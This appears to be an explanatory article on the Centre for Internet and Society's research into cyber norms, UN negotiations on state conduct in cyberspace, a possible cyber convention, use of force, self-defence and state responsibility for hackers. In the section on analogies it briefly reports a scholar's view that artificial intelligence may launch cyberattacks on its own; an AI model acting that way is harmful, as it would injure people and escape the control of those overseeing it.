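# The Centre for Internet and Society (India) on cyber norms and international law in cyberspace

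## The UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace and the work of CIS

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) is a non-profit research organisation with offices in Bengaluru, India. Its subjects include access to technology for people with disabilities, privacy, telecommunications and cybersecurity. In 2018 its researchers also began to publish on the diplomatic question of which rules bind states when they disrupt or damage one another's computer systems.

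Governments have discussed state conduct in cyberspace at the United Nations since 1998. They have affirmed several times, by consensus, that international law applies to states' use of information and communication technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for computers, networks and the software on them. They still disagree about how particular rules apply and whether a new treaty is needed. So far they have agreed largely on cyber norms, which are shared expectations about how states should behave in cyberspace. The norms agreed at the UN are voluntary and not legally binding.

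### The CIS programme

Arindrajit Basu wrote most of the Centre's work on the UN talks. He was a research lead there in May 2021, and the latest piece on the Centre for Internet and Society's author page *Arindrajit Basu* dates from October 2022. Elonnai Hickok co-wrote several of the main texts and helped to edit another. Basu also drafted the Centre for Internet and Society's *The Geopolitics of Cyberspace*, a catalogue of its research from 2018 to 2021 that also covers digital trade, human rights, India's relations with China and the United States, and emerging technologies. On cyber norms and international law its main entries are these:

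- May 2018: Basu and Hickok, *Conceptualizing an International Security Architecture for Cyberspace*, a briefing for the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international body that proposed norms of its own
- July 2018: Basu, *The Potential for the Normative Regulation of Cyberspace*, a white paper on self-defence, attribution, cyber weapons and countermeasures
- November 2018: Basu and Hickok, *Cyberspace and External Affairs*, a memorandum for India
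- September 2019: Basu and Karan Saini, *Setting International Norms of Cyber Conflict is Hard*
- November 2019: Basu, *India's Role in Global Cyber Policy Formulation*
- 2020: Basu, the CIS submission to the UN's Open-Ended Working Group
- 2020: Basu and Hickok, *Conceptualizing an International Framework for Active Private Cyber Defence*
- December 2020: Basu and Karthik Nachiappan, *Will India Negotiate in Cyberspace?*
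- May 2021: Basu, Poetranto and Lau, *The UN Struggles to Make Progress on Securing Cyberspace*, written with two researchers at the University of Toronto

### Norms, treaties and custom

Much of the argument at the UN is about the legal form of rules, and a norm that UN experts agreed in 2015 shows why the form matters. In Basu's summary, a state should not knowingly allow internationally wrongful acts to be committed with ICTs from its territory. Such an act is a breach of an international obligation for which a state is responsible. Suppose that agents of country A use servers in country B to cut off the electricity in country C, and B's government does nothing after C warns it.

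If the voluntary norm is the only rule, C can complain and other governments can join in, but B has broken no law. If B had joined a treaty with the same wording, its inaction would breach a legal duty and C could demand redress. Countries outside the treaty would have no obligations under it. Customary international law forms when states generally act in a certain way in the belief that the law requires it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Once a custom exists, it binds states in general, including those that never agreed to it in writing.

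The same expectation can be both a voluntary norm and a rule of customary international law. Many lawyers hold that B already has a customary duty, called due diligence, to take reasonable steps against harmful use of its territory. The European Union took this view in July 2026, when it listed due diligence among the rules of international law that apply in cyberspace, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a machine-made transcript. But the law professor Duncan Hollis (2021), in *A Brief Primer on International Law and Cyberspace*, listed it among the rules that a few states had refused to accept for online activity. So the voluntary status of the 2015 text does not settle whether B broke the law.

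Custom is difficult to prove in cyberspace because states long kept quiet about what they did there and what they thought the law allowed. When Hollis wrote, the vast majority had published no view. Five years later, the EU said that over 100 states had published a position, alone or through a regional group. These papers are good evidence of what governments believe the law is, but much weaker evidence of how their agencies behave. Brazil cautioned at the same United Nations meeting that a lack of protest against a state's conduct does not mean other states have accepted it as lawful.

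The *Tallinn Manual* is a study by independent experts of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. A NATO-accredited centre convened the experts, and the American legal scholar Michael Schmitt directed their work. The second edition came out in 2017. The manual does not bind states, and Basu reports two objections to treating it as authoritative. Arvind Gupta, then India's deputy national security adviser, called it useful but said it could not reflect current law because there was too little state practice behind it. The Chinese scholar Chen Qi pointed out that the experts disagreed among themselves in the commentary and took their test for a "use of force" from Schmitt's own earlier writing. Chen concluded that the manual was an American bid to control the rules. Basu saw this as a reason to use the manual carefully, but still treated it as a guide to hard questions.

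### From the Russian proposal to the 2015 report

Russia began the UN discussion in 1998 by proposing a treaty, modelled on arms control, to restrict cyber attacks and cyber weapons. The United States opposed it and few other states supported it. The "principles of international information security" that Russia sent to the Secretary-General in 1999 also gained little support, as Basu and colleagues recount. Governments turned instead to voluntary norms and to confidence-building measures, practical steps such as naming contact points that lower the risk of misunderstanding. The Missile Technology Control Regime, in which states coordinate limits on missile exports without a treaty, was a precedent for this approach.

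The UN held these talks through the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small group of state-appointed experts that it convened six times between 2004 and 2021. The GGE worked by consensus. The first group, with members from 15 countries, could not agree on a report, but the second agreed on one in 2010.

The breakthrough came in the 2013 report, in which the experts agreed that international law, state sovereignty and human rights all apply in cyberspace. They also agreed that states must not use proxies to commit cyber attacks or let non-state actors launch attacks from their territory. In 2015 the next group expanded this into a list of eleven norms, which diplomats still work from. The list includes the norm about territory and asks states not to damage one another's critical infrastructure. Neither report went far into how the law applies, so experts from Washington and Moscow could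 both agree that it does while holding quite different views of what it permitted.

Membership was contentious throughout. The five permanent members of the Security Council sat on each of the first five groups, while most countries never had a seat.

### The failure of 2017

The UN asked the group that met in 2016 and 2017 to study how international law applies, which is the question its predecessors had mostly left alone. The group broke up in June 2017 without a report. Only two of its members, Cuba and the United States, published statements afterwards, and Basu worked out from these that the experts had split over three matters:

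- countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that a wronged state may take to make the responsible state stop
- self-defence, the right under Article 51 of the UN Charter to respond to an armed attack
- international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how states fight armed conflicts and protects civilians

Cuba's stated reason was that applying these rules would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and legitimise one state punishing another. Michele Markoff, the US expert, replied that governments which refused to affirm the rules seemed to believe they could act in cyberspace without limits. Schmitt sided with the US, saying that the Cuban position had no basis in law and that the states behind it wanted a strategic advantage, since they were seldom the victims of unlawful cyber attacks. The Indian analyst Arun Mohan Sukumar thought instead that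 the dissenters did not want militarily advanced states to write the rules. He still considered them mistaken, because every state gains from predictability.

China and Russia's part in the blocking is less certain than later accounts suggest. In 2018 Basu wrote that they had "reportedly" taken part; by 2021 he and his co-authors stated without qualification that both had backed Cuba. Even if Schmitt is right about motives, that does not refute Cuba's argument. Cuba made the argument more fully in the United Nations debate in July 2026. Its delegate said that if international humanitarian law (IHL) applies automatically, governments will equate a cyberattack with a military one and invoke self-defence, although no impartial body exists to establish who was responsible. Brazil replied that, by this reasoning, the existence of IHL would itself legitimise the use of force.

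### Two forums, then a permanent one

After 2017, Russia sponsored a resolution for an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), a forum on state conduct in cyberspace that every UN member could join, and the United States sponsored one for another Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The two bodies worked in parallel from 2019, and both produced consensus reports in 2021.

Basu and colleagues were unimpressed by the OEWG's March 2021 report, which followed 110 hours of statements and some 200 written submissions. They found that it mostly repeated the earlier GGE reports. It contained no reference to IHL, probably because China, Cuba, Venezuela and others objected, and nothing on how to hold states accountable. Many of the disputed points went into a chair's summary that states did not have to approve. Their criticism of the content is fair, but the repetition had some value because governments that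 had never sat on a GGE were now endorsing its work.

A second OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025. On 11 July 2025 it adopted its final report by consensus, along with the plan for what Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls the first "permanent mechanism" at the UN for state conduct in cyberspace. During the debate, Digital Watch, a news service on digital policy, reported complaints from delegations that the draft had dropped references to IHL but kept proposals for a new convention, which only a minority supported. At the close, it reported that Russia and like-minded states were also disappointed, in their case with the balance between carrying out old norms and developing new ones. The United States dissociated itself from certain paragraphs on gender and the Sustainable Development Goals.

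The General Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 80/16, and the new body, called the Global Mechanism for short, began work in 2026. It covers the same five topics as before: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building, which means help for states that lack the staff or skills to take part. A plenary meets every year, and a conference reviews the arrangements every fifth year. Two thematic groups meet between plenaries, one on specific security challenges and one on capacity-building. Thailand and others had also asked for a group on international law, but none was created.

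The first meeting, on 30 and 31 March 2026, dealt with procedure. Delegates elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair, after Russia had complained about how her candidacy was approved, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). The meeting ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups.

López had settled the agenda and the choice of group leaders by the first substantive plenary, from 20 to 24 July. States adopted the agenda, which covers 2026 and 2027, without objection. Australia and Egypt will lead the group on threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the one on capacity-building, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Nicaragua and Venezuela objected that member states, not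 the chair, should have made the appointments.

The dispute over outside participants was sharper. Rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, allow a single government to hold up an organisation's accreditation without giving a reason. Governments blocked 50 of the 92 applicants in the first round, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The British delegate complained that those blocked included scholars at the University of Exeter, who had published a handbook in 2025 to help states write their legal positions. The thematic groups hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026. In July, López told delegates that these groups had no template to follow and asked for flexibility, warning that consensus could not mean "an endless negotiation over every word", according to the UN transcript of the final day.

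### The divide between the two camps

Both camps invoke sovereignty but mean different things by it. In Basu's account, China and Russia treat it as absolute. They hold that each state may manage its own "network frontiers" and control the information that crosses them, because foreign content can undermine its authority. They therefore prefer the term "information security". Britain and the United States object that defining security this way makes information itself the threat and invites censorship. They speak of an open internet and the free flow of information, which sounds to China like a licence for foreign interference.

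States divide along similar lines over legal form. Russia has argued since the 1990s that existing law does not fit cyberspace well enough and that states need a treaty written for it. The United States and its allies answer that existing law already applies, and that voluntary norms can cover the gaps in peacetime. In July 2026 Russia's delegate framed the issue as one of enforcement, saying that states can *observe* voluntary rules but can *implement* only treaty obligations, and that only a treaty would remove differences of interpretation. Russia has circulated a concept for a UN convention on international information security, which China called a very good basis for discussion. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by NAIIS, a Russian association that attended, describes progress towards binding obligations as the new body's most important function.

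Iran and Russia both pointed to the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025 and had 78 signatories by July. Iran asked, in effect, why states had negotiated the convention if existing law was enough. The convention shows that a global treaty on a digital subject is possible, but it is weaker evidence of a gap in the law on state conduct, because it is chiefly about prosecuting individuals and helping other countries' police to do so.

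At the morning meeting on international law on 22 July, Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela asked for a new binding instrument. South Korea, Israel and Ukraine opposed one outright, and Ireland called the idea premature. France said the states pushing hardest for a treaty were the ones violating existing law, a charge aimed at Russia over its war in Ukraine.

Many governments fit neither camp. In 2021 Basu and colleagues described India, Indonesia and South Africa as "swing states" that had put little diplomatic effort into the talks. Kiribati, with a delegation of three, told the United Nations meeting in July that its doubts about new obligations were about timing, because small states first need lawyers who can work with the existing rules. After three years in the cybercrime negotiations, its networks at home were no better defended. Brazil saw no contradiction between applying existing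 law now and adding special rules later. Any of these governments could in principle help broker a compromise, but the Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each still block one.

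## How cyber norms form, and whether a treaty is needed

International relations scholar Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis argued in 2016 that most cyber norm projects treat a norm as a product, concentrating on what the text should say and paying little attention to how it will work in countries with different economies and politics. In their view, a norm grows out of a particular setting after the main actors have dealt with one another for some time.

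Basu adopted this criticism in his July 2018 white paper and drew two conclusions from it. Governments may fail to agree at all, as in 2017, because drafters ignore the conditions each government works in. Even a text that every government accepts may change nothing if nobody has attended to the process that gets states to follow it.

### Three phases of a negotiation

Hickok and Basu had described that process two months earlier in a memo published in the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Briefings from the Research Advisory Group* (2018). They drew on William Zartman and Maureen Berman, who divide the making of an international regime into three phases. In the diagnostic phase, governments find out whether an agreement is possible and who their allies are. In the formula phase, they settle the broad terms, and in the details phase, they fill those terms in and sometimes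 turn them into law.

The memo also uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Robert Axelrod made famous. If two players meet only once, each does best by cheating. If they expect to meet again for an unknown number of rounds, each can punish the other later, so cooperating can be the better choice. Suppose cooperation earns each state 3 points a round, a state that cheats a cooperating partner earns 5, and both earn 1 in every round after cooperation breaks down. Cheating gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later round, so it benefits only a state that values each round at less than half the one before. If the victim identifies the cheater only one time in four, that threshold rises from a half to four-fifths, and many more states will be tempted to cheat. Hickok and Basu thought this problem especially acute in cyberspace, where attackers are hard to identify and states therefore have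 a reason to break rules they have already accepted.

Hickok and Basu's *Lessons Learned from Historical Precedents in the Norms Formation Process* compares four earlier sets of negotiations, on the law of the sea, war, trade and climate. All four dealt with something useful to every participant and involved rival blocs. The paper sets out how long the talks took and how delegates made decisions. The table also covers what the United States did.

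| Regime | Length of the talks | Decision rule | The United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the sea | 15 years: 6 on diagnosis, 2 on the formula, 7 on details | Consensus or close to it | Refused to sign in 1982 |
| Ban on the use of force | 1925–1929 for the Kellogg–Briand Pact; under a year from the 1944 draft to the UN Charter | Agreement among the major powers | Joined both |
| IHL | Quick for the 1949 Geneva Conventions; 1974–1977 for the Additional Protocols | Majority votes, with bargaining on the main disputes | Ratified the conventions but not the 1977 protocols |
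| Trade | Quick for the 1947 tariff agreement; 8 years for the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Simple majority, later consensus | Joined both |
| Paris Agreement on climate | Two weeks in 2015, after four decades of environmental law | Consensus, with objectors expected to propose alternatives | Announced in 2017 that it would leave |

The law of the sea shows the phases most clearly. A preparatory committee first listed 150 subjects in 23 groups. Delegates then agreed to work by consensus, because developing countries had enough votes to pass a treaty that rich countries would have abandoned. They also agreed to negotiate a single package. Coastal states would control the resources within 200 miles of their shores, and in exchange the maritime powers would get a narrow 12-mile territorial sea and a right of passage through straits. Delegates spent the remaining seven years on the details,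 including a long dispute over who could mine the deep seabed.

Hickok and Basu concluded that the cyber talks had muddled this order. The 2013 and 2015 reports had "the makings of a broad formula", but governments still disagreed about what cyberspace is and how far sovereignty extends in it. The next group of experts nevertheless moved on to details such as self-defence.

They made eleven recommendations, among them:

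- include every state, and give companies and civil society a seat as interested parties
- reuse existing drafts, including the *Tallinn Manual*
- let like-minded coalitions and small informal groups work out positions first
- decide by consensus, but oblige anyone who objects to propose another way forward
- set no fixed deadline
- use international law to frame the argument, but leave its detailed application until governments have a formula
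- postpone binding obligations and a court for cyber disputes

The UN talks are now open to every member, but a government can still block a text without offering an alternative.

All four negotiations in the comparison ended in agreement, so it cannot show whether failed negotiations had the same features. Hickok and Basu also understated the effect of losing a major power. They wrote that the American refusal to sign the law of the sea convention did not matter for the regime's survival. But the convention came into force only in 1994, the year states rewrote its seabed-mining rules to meet the objections of the United States and other industrial countries.

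A harder problem is finding an exchange for cyberspace like the one between the maritime powers and the coastal states, which each had something the other wanted. Hickok and Basu did not identify one, and without it a better order of business may not produce a deal.

Their advice to put off the details is also in tension with Basu's white paper of July 2018, which urged India to take a position on each question that had divided the experts in 2017. The two are compatible if a government works out its own legal views early and the UN leaves the common text until later. But governments can become less willing to compromise once they have published their positions, which makes common wording harder to agree on.

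### The case for one convention

In April 2020, Basu (2020), in *CIS Comments on 'Pre Draft' of the Report*, responded to an early version of the Open-Ended Working Group's report. CIS's case for a single broad convention rests on four premises:

1. One text would give states more certainty than general law and scattered voluntary norms.
2. A convention would create duties that states could enforce against one another.
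3. Security and development belong together, so one instrument should deal with both.
4. Fragmented rules weaken poorer states.

The premise about certainty is the weakest, because negotiators often reach agreement by using vague words. In the 1970s, delegates revising the laws of war could not agree on when guerrilla fighters should qualify as prisoners of war. They settled on a rule that fighters must identify themselves once there is "deployment", a term that Hickok and Basu called convenient because nobody understood what it meant. A cyber convention drafted by Russia and the United States would probably contain many such terms.

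Enforceable duties would improve on voluntary norms, but they are harder to agree on. The memo for the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace describes this effect in trade. The 1947 tariff agreement imposed little legal discipline, so countries had less reason to contest its terms. Once the WTO made obligations binding, countries fought harder over each one, and some turned to regional deals instead. Enforcement also depends on an institution, which can fail. Hickok and Basu cited the WTO's Appellate Body as a model for a later cyber tribunal. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

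The link with development is more promising because it could supply the missing exchange, in which poorer states accept duties to police their networks in return for money, training and equipment to help them do it. Without that help, a government that cannot detect attacks from its territory can do little to fulfil a duty to stop them.

Fragmentation favours powerful states, which can choose the forum that suits them, while a small foreign ministry cannot staff several at once. In the law of the sea talks, more than 120 developing countries gained influence from their numbers by negotiating together in one place. But a single large negotiation is also expensive for small states, as Kiribati's complaint about its three years in the cybercrime talks shows.

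Two years earlier, Basu had sounded much less ambitious. In his white paper, he called an all-encompassing treaty on cyber weapons possibly "too idealistic a goal" and said that regional or strategic groupings might be the way forward in the short run, until all states could agree on a minimum. The two texts differ mainly in the scope of the treaty they discuss. A convention on conduct could protect hospitals or oblige states to help one another without defining or banning any weapon.

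They do differ on fragmentation, although the white paper presents it as a temporary stage and notes that the law of the sea also began in fragments. The memo's warning that the process was not ready for rigid legal duties is harder to reconcile with the 2020 comments, since states had not agreed on a new formula in the meantime. The case for a convention is therefore stronger as a long-term aim than as a proposal for immediate negotiation. An essay that the Centre published in October 2019 took a middle course, with "red lines" for clearly prohibited acts and softer norms for the rest.

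In the meantime, CIS emphasised confidence-building measures. Basu observed that voluntary norms leave governments free to interpret the law as they like, and thought such a system might bring stability only if countries constantly cooperated in practice. He suggested starting with technical matters, as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had done with emergency response and information security. Countries' computer emergency response teams, which handle serious incidents, can exchange warnings without agreeing on the law of self-defence. These contacts make an accident less likely to become a crisis, but do little to stop a government that has decided to attack.

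### Cyber weapons as the hard case

A treaty on cyber weapons would first have to define them. The scholars Thomas Rid and Peter McBurney define a cyber weapon as code used or designed to threaten or cause physical, functional or mental harm. Some governments have used definitions so broad that a news website could count as a weapon. Russia has included mass psychological manipulation among the harms, and Cuba has included the overthrow of governments.

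Dual use makes the difficulty worse, because a security researcher and an attacker may run the same program and differ only in their intentions. The American political scientist Joseph Nye concluded that a ban on possession would not work and that states should instead prohibit attacks on certain targets. His precedent was the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession.

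Verification may be harder still. Many cyber weapons depend on a software flaw that the manufacturer does not know about, and they stop working once the manufacturer fixes it. A state that showed its weapons to inspectors would therefore risk making them useless. Basu quoted the researcher Chelsey Slack's conclusion that such problems "ultimately render a treaty approach unfeasible", and proposed working with three existing regimes instead.

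IHL already prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians. Basu put NotPetya, the malware that spread around the world in 2017 disguised as ransomware, in this class. He inferred that the law also bans developing such weapons, but a ban on use does not by itself ban development, as Nye's example of the Geneva Protocol shows. IHL also applies mainly during armed conflict, and most cyber operations take place outside one.

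The Budapest Convention is a treaty on cybercrime that the Council of Europe drew up in 2001. Its Article 4 requires each state to make damaging or deleting data "without right" a crime in its domestic law. Basu misread the article as an obligation on states themselves to refrain from such acts. The article helps police pursue people who make or sell malicious code, but does not restrain a government that authorises its own agency to use it.

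Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 they extended these controls to products for creating or running "intrusion software", which evades monitoring or defeats a computer's defences. Security researchers protested that the rules would criminalise their work, and in December 2017 the members agreed on exemptions. Basu saw the change as proof that the arrangement was flexible, but noted that enforcement varies considerably between countries.

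None of the three regimes deals directly with a state that builds a tool at home and uses it abroad in peacetime. The later UN Convention against Cybercrime, which is also aimed at individuals, does not cover this case either, so the dispute over state cyber weapons remains unresolved. The new convention does weaken the argument that cybercrime rules must come from a European text. According to Basu, India and Brazil had stayed out of the Budapest Convention because they had no part in drafting it, whereas every UN member could take part in negotiating the new one.

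### Security for people as well as states

CIS used "security" in a wider sense than most diplomats. Basu described it as a state of feeling secure, which is more than the absence of harm, and warned India against using national security as a "trump card" over privacy and free expression. CIS wanted to protect people, if necessary from their own state, whereas China and Russia wanted to protect the state from information. It therefore counted internet shutdowns and the trade in surveillance tools among the threats, although governments order the shutdowns and buy many of the tools.

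CIS raised the same concern in its comments on six norms that the Global Commission drafted in Singapore. Basu, Grover and Hickok (2019), in *Response to GCSC on request for consultation*, objected to undefined thresholds such as "reasonable" and "significant". One draft norm told states and others not to tamper with products during development or production if this might "substantially impair the stability of cyberspace". CIS wanted to delete the condition because tampering at these stages can affect people who are not its target, whereas an investigator with legal authority can target a particular device later.

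Another draft covered software flaws that a government discovers and may prefer to exploit in secret. CIS asked for a rebuttable presumption in favour of disclosure, a ban on indefinite secrecy and periodic review of each decision to withhold. It also added the words "within their territory" to a norm on basic "cyber hygiene" (routine protective measures), so that no state could use the norm to impose its own laws abroad.

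Basu and colleagues also proposed two new norms. One would stop states from using companies' technology, or coercing companies that operate abroad, for offensive cyber operations, espionage or mass surveillance. Their main example was the US National Security Agency, which obtained data through American internet and telephone companies. This is the proposal least likely to spread, because countries that are home to global technology firms would have to give up the lasting advantage that such access gives them. The other norm would oblige states to give technical assistance to those with less capacity. It has a better chance of spreading because donors already run such programmes. The 2020 comments later made the same link between security and development.

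### Whether analogies mislead

Pukhraj Singh, a threat intelligence analyst who has worked with the Indian government, criticised the legal approach more fundamentally. In a 2019 guest post, which CIS published with a note that the views were his alone, he questioned the habit of reasoning about cyberwar by analogy with conventional war. He drew on the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord, who compared the two on control, proportionality, accessibility and discrimination between targets. Bringsjord argued that these features of conventional war do not carry over to cyberwar, because almost every object is becoming digital and artificial intelligence may launch attacks on its own.

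Singh added that private companies own much of the infrastructure on which cyber operations take place, and hold much of the intelligence about them. He expected companies, more than governments, to produce workable norms. He also thought well-meant rules could be unfair, because only the most capable teams can pass over an easy target, such as an election system, and still achieve their aim. Weaker states would have to break the rule or give up the operation.

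In a 2019 piece for the Modern War Institute (MWI) at West Point, the US military academy, Basu and Karan Saini, a security technologist at CIS, replied to a different article by Singh. Singh had argued that the law of war was unworkable because malware planted for spying could later serve as a weapon. They answered that a conventional reconnaissance mission can also turn into an attack. They also disputed the claim that cyber operations are uncontrollable, saying that attackers refine a tool until its effects are reasonably predictable.

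Basu and Saini's main example was Stuxnet, the malware that damaged an Iranian nuclear facility. It infected computers in many countries, including India, but looked for particular Siemens industrial software and reported each machine's identity to the malware's operators. They knew of no documented case of grave harm elsewhere.

Stuxnet shows that an attacker can aim a cyber weapon, so it is possible to obey a rule requiring discrimination. But its makers had detailed knowledge of the equipment they meant to destroy, which few states could acquire. This supports Singh's point about unequal capacity. His objection to analogies is weaker against Hickok and Basu's memo, which compares ways of negotiating and does not assume that a computer network resembles a sea. Private ownership is a bigger problem for them, because they described the law of the sea talks as largely a matter for states.

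Singh had also dismissed the *Tallinn Manual* process as Western-centred. In the MWI essay, Basu and Saini conceded much of this but argued that other countries should contest the rules from inside, since staying away would leave a few powerful states to write them. They borrowed the idea from the legal scholar Monica Hakimi, who holds that arguing in legal terms can itself help opponents build a common project.

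*Cybernorms*, a civil society report by Ferrari, Kumar and colleagues, including Basu, examines whether such norms affect conduct "in real life". It begins with 2021, when UN negotiators made some progress on norms while attackers struck oil pipelines, airlines, meat-packing companies and vaccine suppliers. Investigators attributed several of the attacks to states. This is evidence against the claim that agreement at the UN quickly restrains behaviour, but it does not prove the norms useless. The Kellogg–Briand Pact renounced war about a decade before the Second World War, and its language still helped the drafters of the UN Charter ban the use of force.

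## Self-defence, humanitarian law, attribution and countermeasures

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. A government that has just lost part of its power grid to hackers must decide whether the attack broke this rule, whether it triggers the right of self-defence under Article 51, and which state is responsible. It must also know how it can lawfully respond if it may not use force. Basu addressed these questions in three briefs in his July 2018 white paper. He said he wanted to lay out considerations for Indian officials, not recommend positions, but he did recommend positions on several points.

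### When a cyber operation is a use of force

Under the *Tallinn Manual*, an operation that injures or kills people, or damages or destroys objects, is a use of force. Harold Koh, then legal adviser to the US State Department, took a similar view in 2012, comparing the effects with those of a bomb or a missile. An operation that only disrupts economic life is usually not a use of force. For cases in between, the manual lists eight factors to guide judgment. Basu's paper refers to eight factors but labels only seven, because it includes state involvement in the entry on military character.

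Basu's main Indian example is one of these middle cases. He suggested that an attack on the central database of Aadhaar, India's national identity system, combined with a leak of biometric data, may amount to a use of force. The database holds the fingerprints and iris scans of more than a billion people. A foreign agency could copy and publish these records without changing or deleting anything.

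| Factor | What it asks | The Aadhaar leak |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much death, injury or damage was there? | None directly, though people cannot replace their fingerprints |
| Immediacy | How soon did the effects appear? | Publication is immediate, but fraud may follow over years |
| Directness | Did the operation itself cause the harm? | Mostly not, since criminals would have to use the data |
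| Invasiveness | Did it penetrate a secure system inside the country? | Yes, one of India's most sensitive |
| Measurability | Can anyone quantify the effects? | The stolen records, yes; the later fraud, hardly |
| Military character | Did armed forces carry it out, or were they the target? | The target is civilian; the attacker might be military |
| State involvement | Was a state behind it? | Yes, by assumption |
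| Presumptive legality | Do states generally accept this kind of act as something other than force? | It resembles espionage, which they do not treat as force |

Invasiveness and state involvement support calling the operation a use of force, but severity, the most important factor in the manual, weighs against it. The case could be much stronger for an attack that corrupted records in the same database. Many poor Indians use Aadhaar to collect subsidised food, and such an attack might keep rations from them for weeks and cause deaths.

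Another reason Basu gave is that India has designated the database a "protected system" under Section 70 of its Information Technology Act, which makes unauthorised access a serious crime. This is a weak basis for an international claim. If a national designation could lower the threshold, any government could widen the meaning of "force" by publishing a notice, without other states' agreement. The designation has some value as evidence, because it shows that India restricted access and warns foreign agencies how seriously it would take an intrusion. It counts for more under the UN's voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure, since states decide for themselves which of their systems are critical.

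### From force to armed attack

A state may use force in self-defence only if the force used against it amounts to an armed attack. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, judged by their "scale and effects". The *Tallinn Manual* applies the same test. A cyber operation qualifies if it seriously injures or kills a number of people or causes significant damage to property. Spying, data theft and brief interruptions of non-essential services do not, so the Aadhaar leak would not be an armed attack even if it counted as a use of force. Jeremy Wright, then the UK's Attorney General, gave clearer examples of operations that would qualify in May 2018, such as disabling air traffic control so that planes crash.

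William Taft, a former State Department legal adviser, argued that the gap between the two thresholds encourages states to make many small attacks, knowing that the victim cannot lawfully respond with force. Judge Bruno Simma of the ICJ proposed a compromise that would let victims respond to lesser military attacks, but under stricter limits of necessity and proportionality. Basu reported both views without choosing between them.

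Taft's concern also arises with pin-prick attacks, each too small to count as an armed attack alone. The Tallinn experts would let a victim add them together if the same attackers carried them out, the incidents are related, their combined scale and effects are grave enough, and the evidence for all this is conclusive. Ten operations that each wreck an electrical substation could therefore amount to an armed attack, but ten thefts of data would not.

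Most lawyers accept that a state may defend itself before an attack begins. The usual test comes from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The need to act must be "instant, overwhelming", with no other means available and no time to deliberate, and the response must be proportionate. The test in the *Tallinn Manual* is whether the victim is about to lose its chance to prevent the attack. The manual distinguishes a logic bomb, which goes off by itself when preset conditions occur, from malware that waits for an operator's command. Planting a logic bomb can make an attack imminent if the conditions are likely to occur, whereas with the other kind an operator must still decide to activate it. A victim that finds either kind can often remove it, and then does not need to use force.

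Force against non-state attackers abroad is more controversial. Article 51 does not say that an armed attack must come from a state, but the ICJ tied the right of self-defence to attacks by states in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. Some governments claim a right to strike groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. A 2016 survey by Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks, which Basu cited, found ten states explicitly in favour and four against. Most of the Tallinn experts would allow such action without the host's consent only if it was the only way to repel the attack. That will seldom be the case with hackers, because the host government or the company that owns the servers can usually disconnect them.

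### A "Cold Start" for cyberspace

Basu thought India could usefully extend its "Cold Start" doctrine to cyberspace. India developed the doctrine after the 2001 attack on its parliament, when the army took weeks to mobilise against Pakistan. It relies on smaller, integrated units near the border that can strike quickly. Basu read Indian war doctrine as permitting pre-emptive operations once continuing provocations together amount to an armed attack.

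Most of his proposals were defensive. India would create streamlined cyber response units and honestly assess the weaknesses in its digital infrastructure, so that an adversary could expect to gain little from attacking. But he also wanted offensive techniques and a credible threat of punishment. He cited the American analyst Martin Libicki's ladder of responses, which rises from diplomatic and economic measures through cyber operations to physical force and finally nuclear force.

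Responding quickly is dangerous in cyberspace because, unlike at a land border, identifying an attacker takes time. The WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017, and the British and American governments did not formally blame North Korea until December. A quick response might hit the wrong country, and a third party could stage small attacks to provoke retaliation. Being ready to strike also requires prior access to the adversary's networks. If Pakistan found Indian malware in its air defences, it could not easily tell whether India was spying or preparing an attack, and both countries have nuclear weapons. India could set up the response units and carry out the survey without adopting a doctrine of pre-emption.

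### When a state answers for hackers

A state is responsible for its own agencies and for groups that depend on it completely, but generally not for private people. The UN's International Law Commission set out the exceptions in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Under Article 8, a state is also responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about how much control this requires.

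In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. But it did not hold the United States responsible for their crimes, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States controlled the specific operations during which the rebels committed them. Under this test, known as effective control, a government can pay and equip a hacking group without being legally responsible for an attack it did not direct.

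The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal adopted a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić. Under this test, a group's wrongful acts can be attributed to a state that has overall control of the group, even if the state did not direct each act. The tribunal was deciding whether a conflict was international, and in 2007 the ICJ refused to extend the tribunal's test to state responsibility. Supporters of overall control apply it only to organised groups, according to *Scenario 05* in an online legal toolkit from the CCDCOE, the centre that convened the Tallinn experts. The effective control test would still apply to loose crowds of volunteers.

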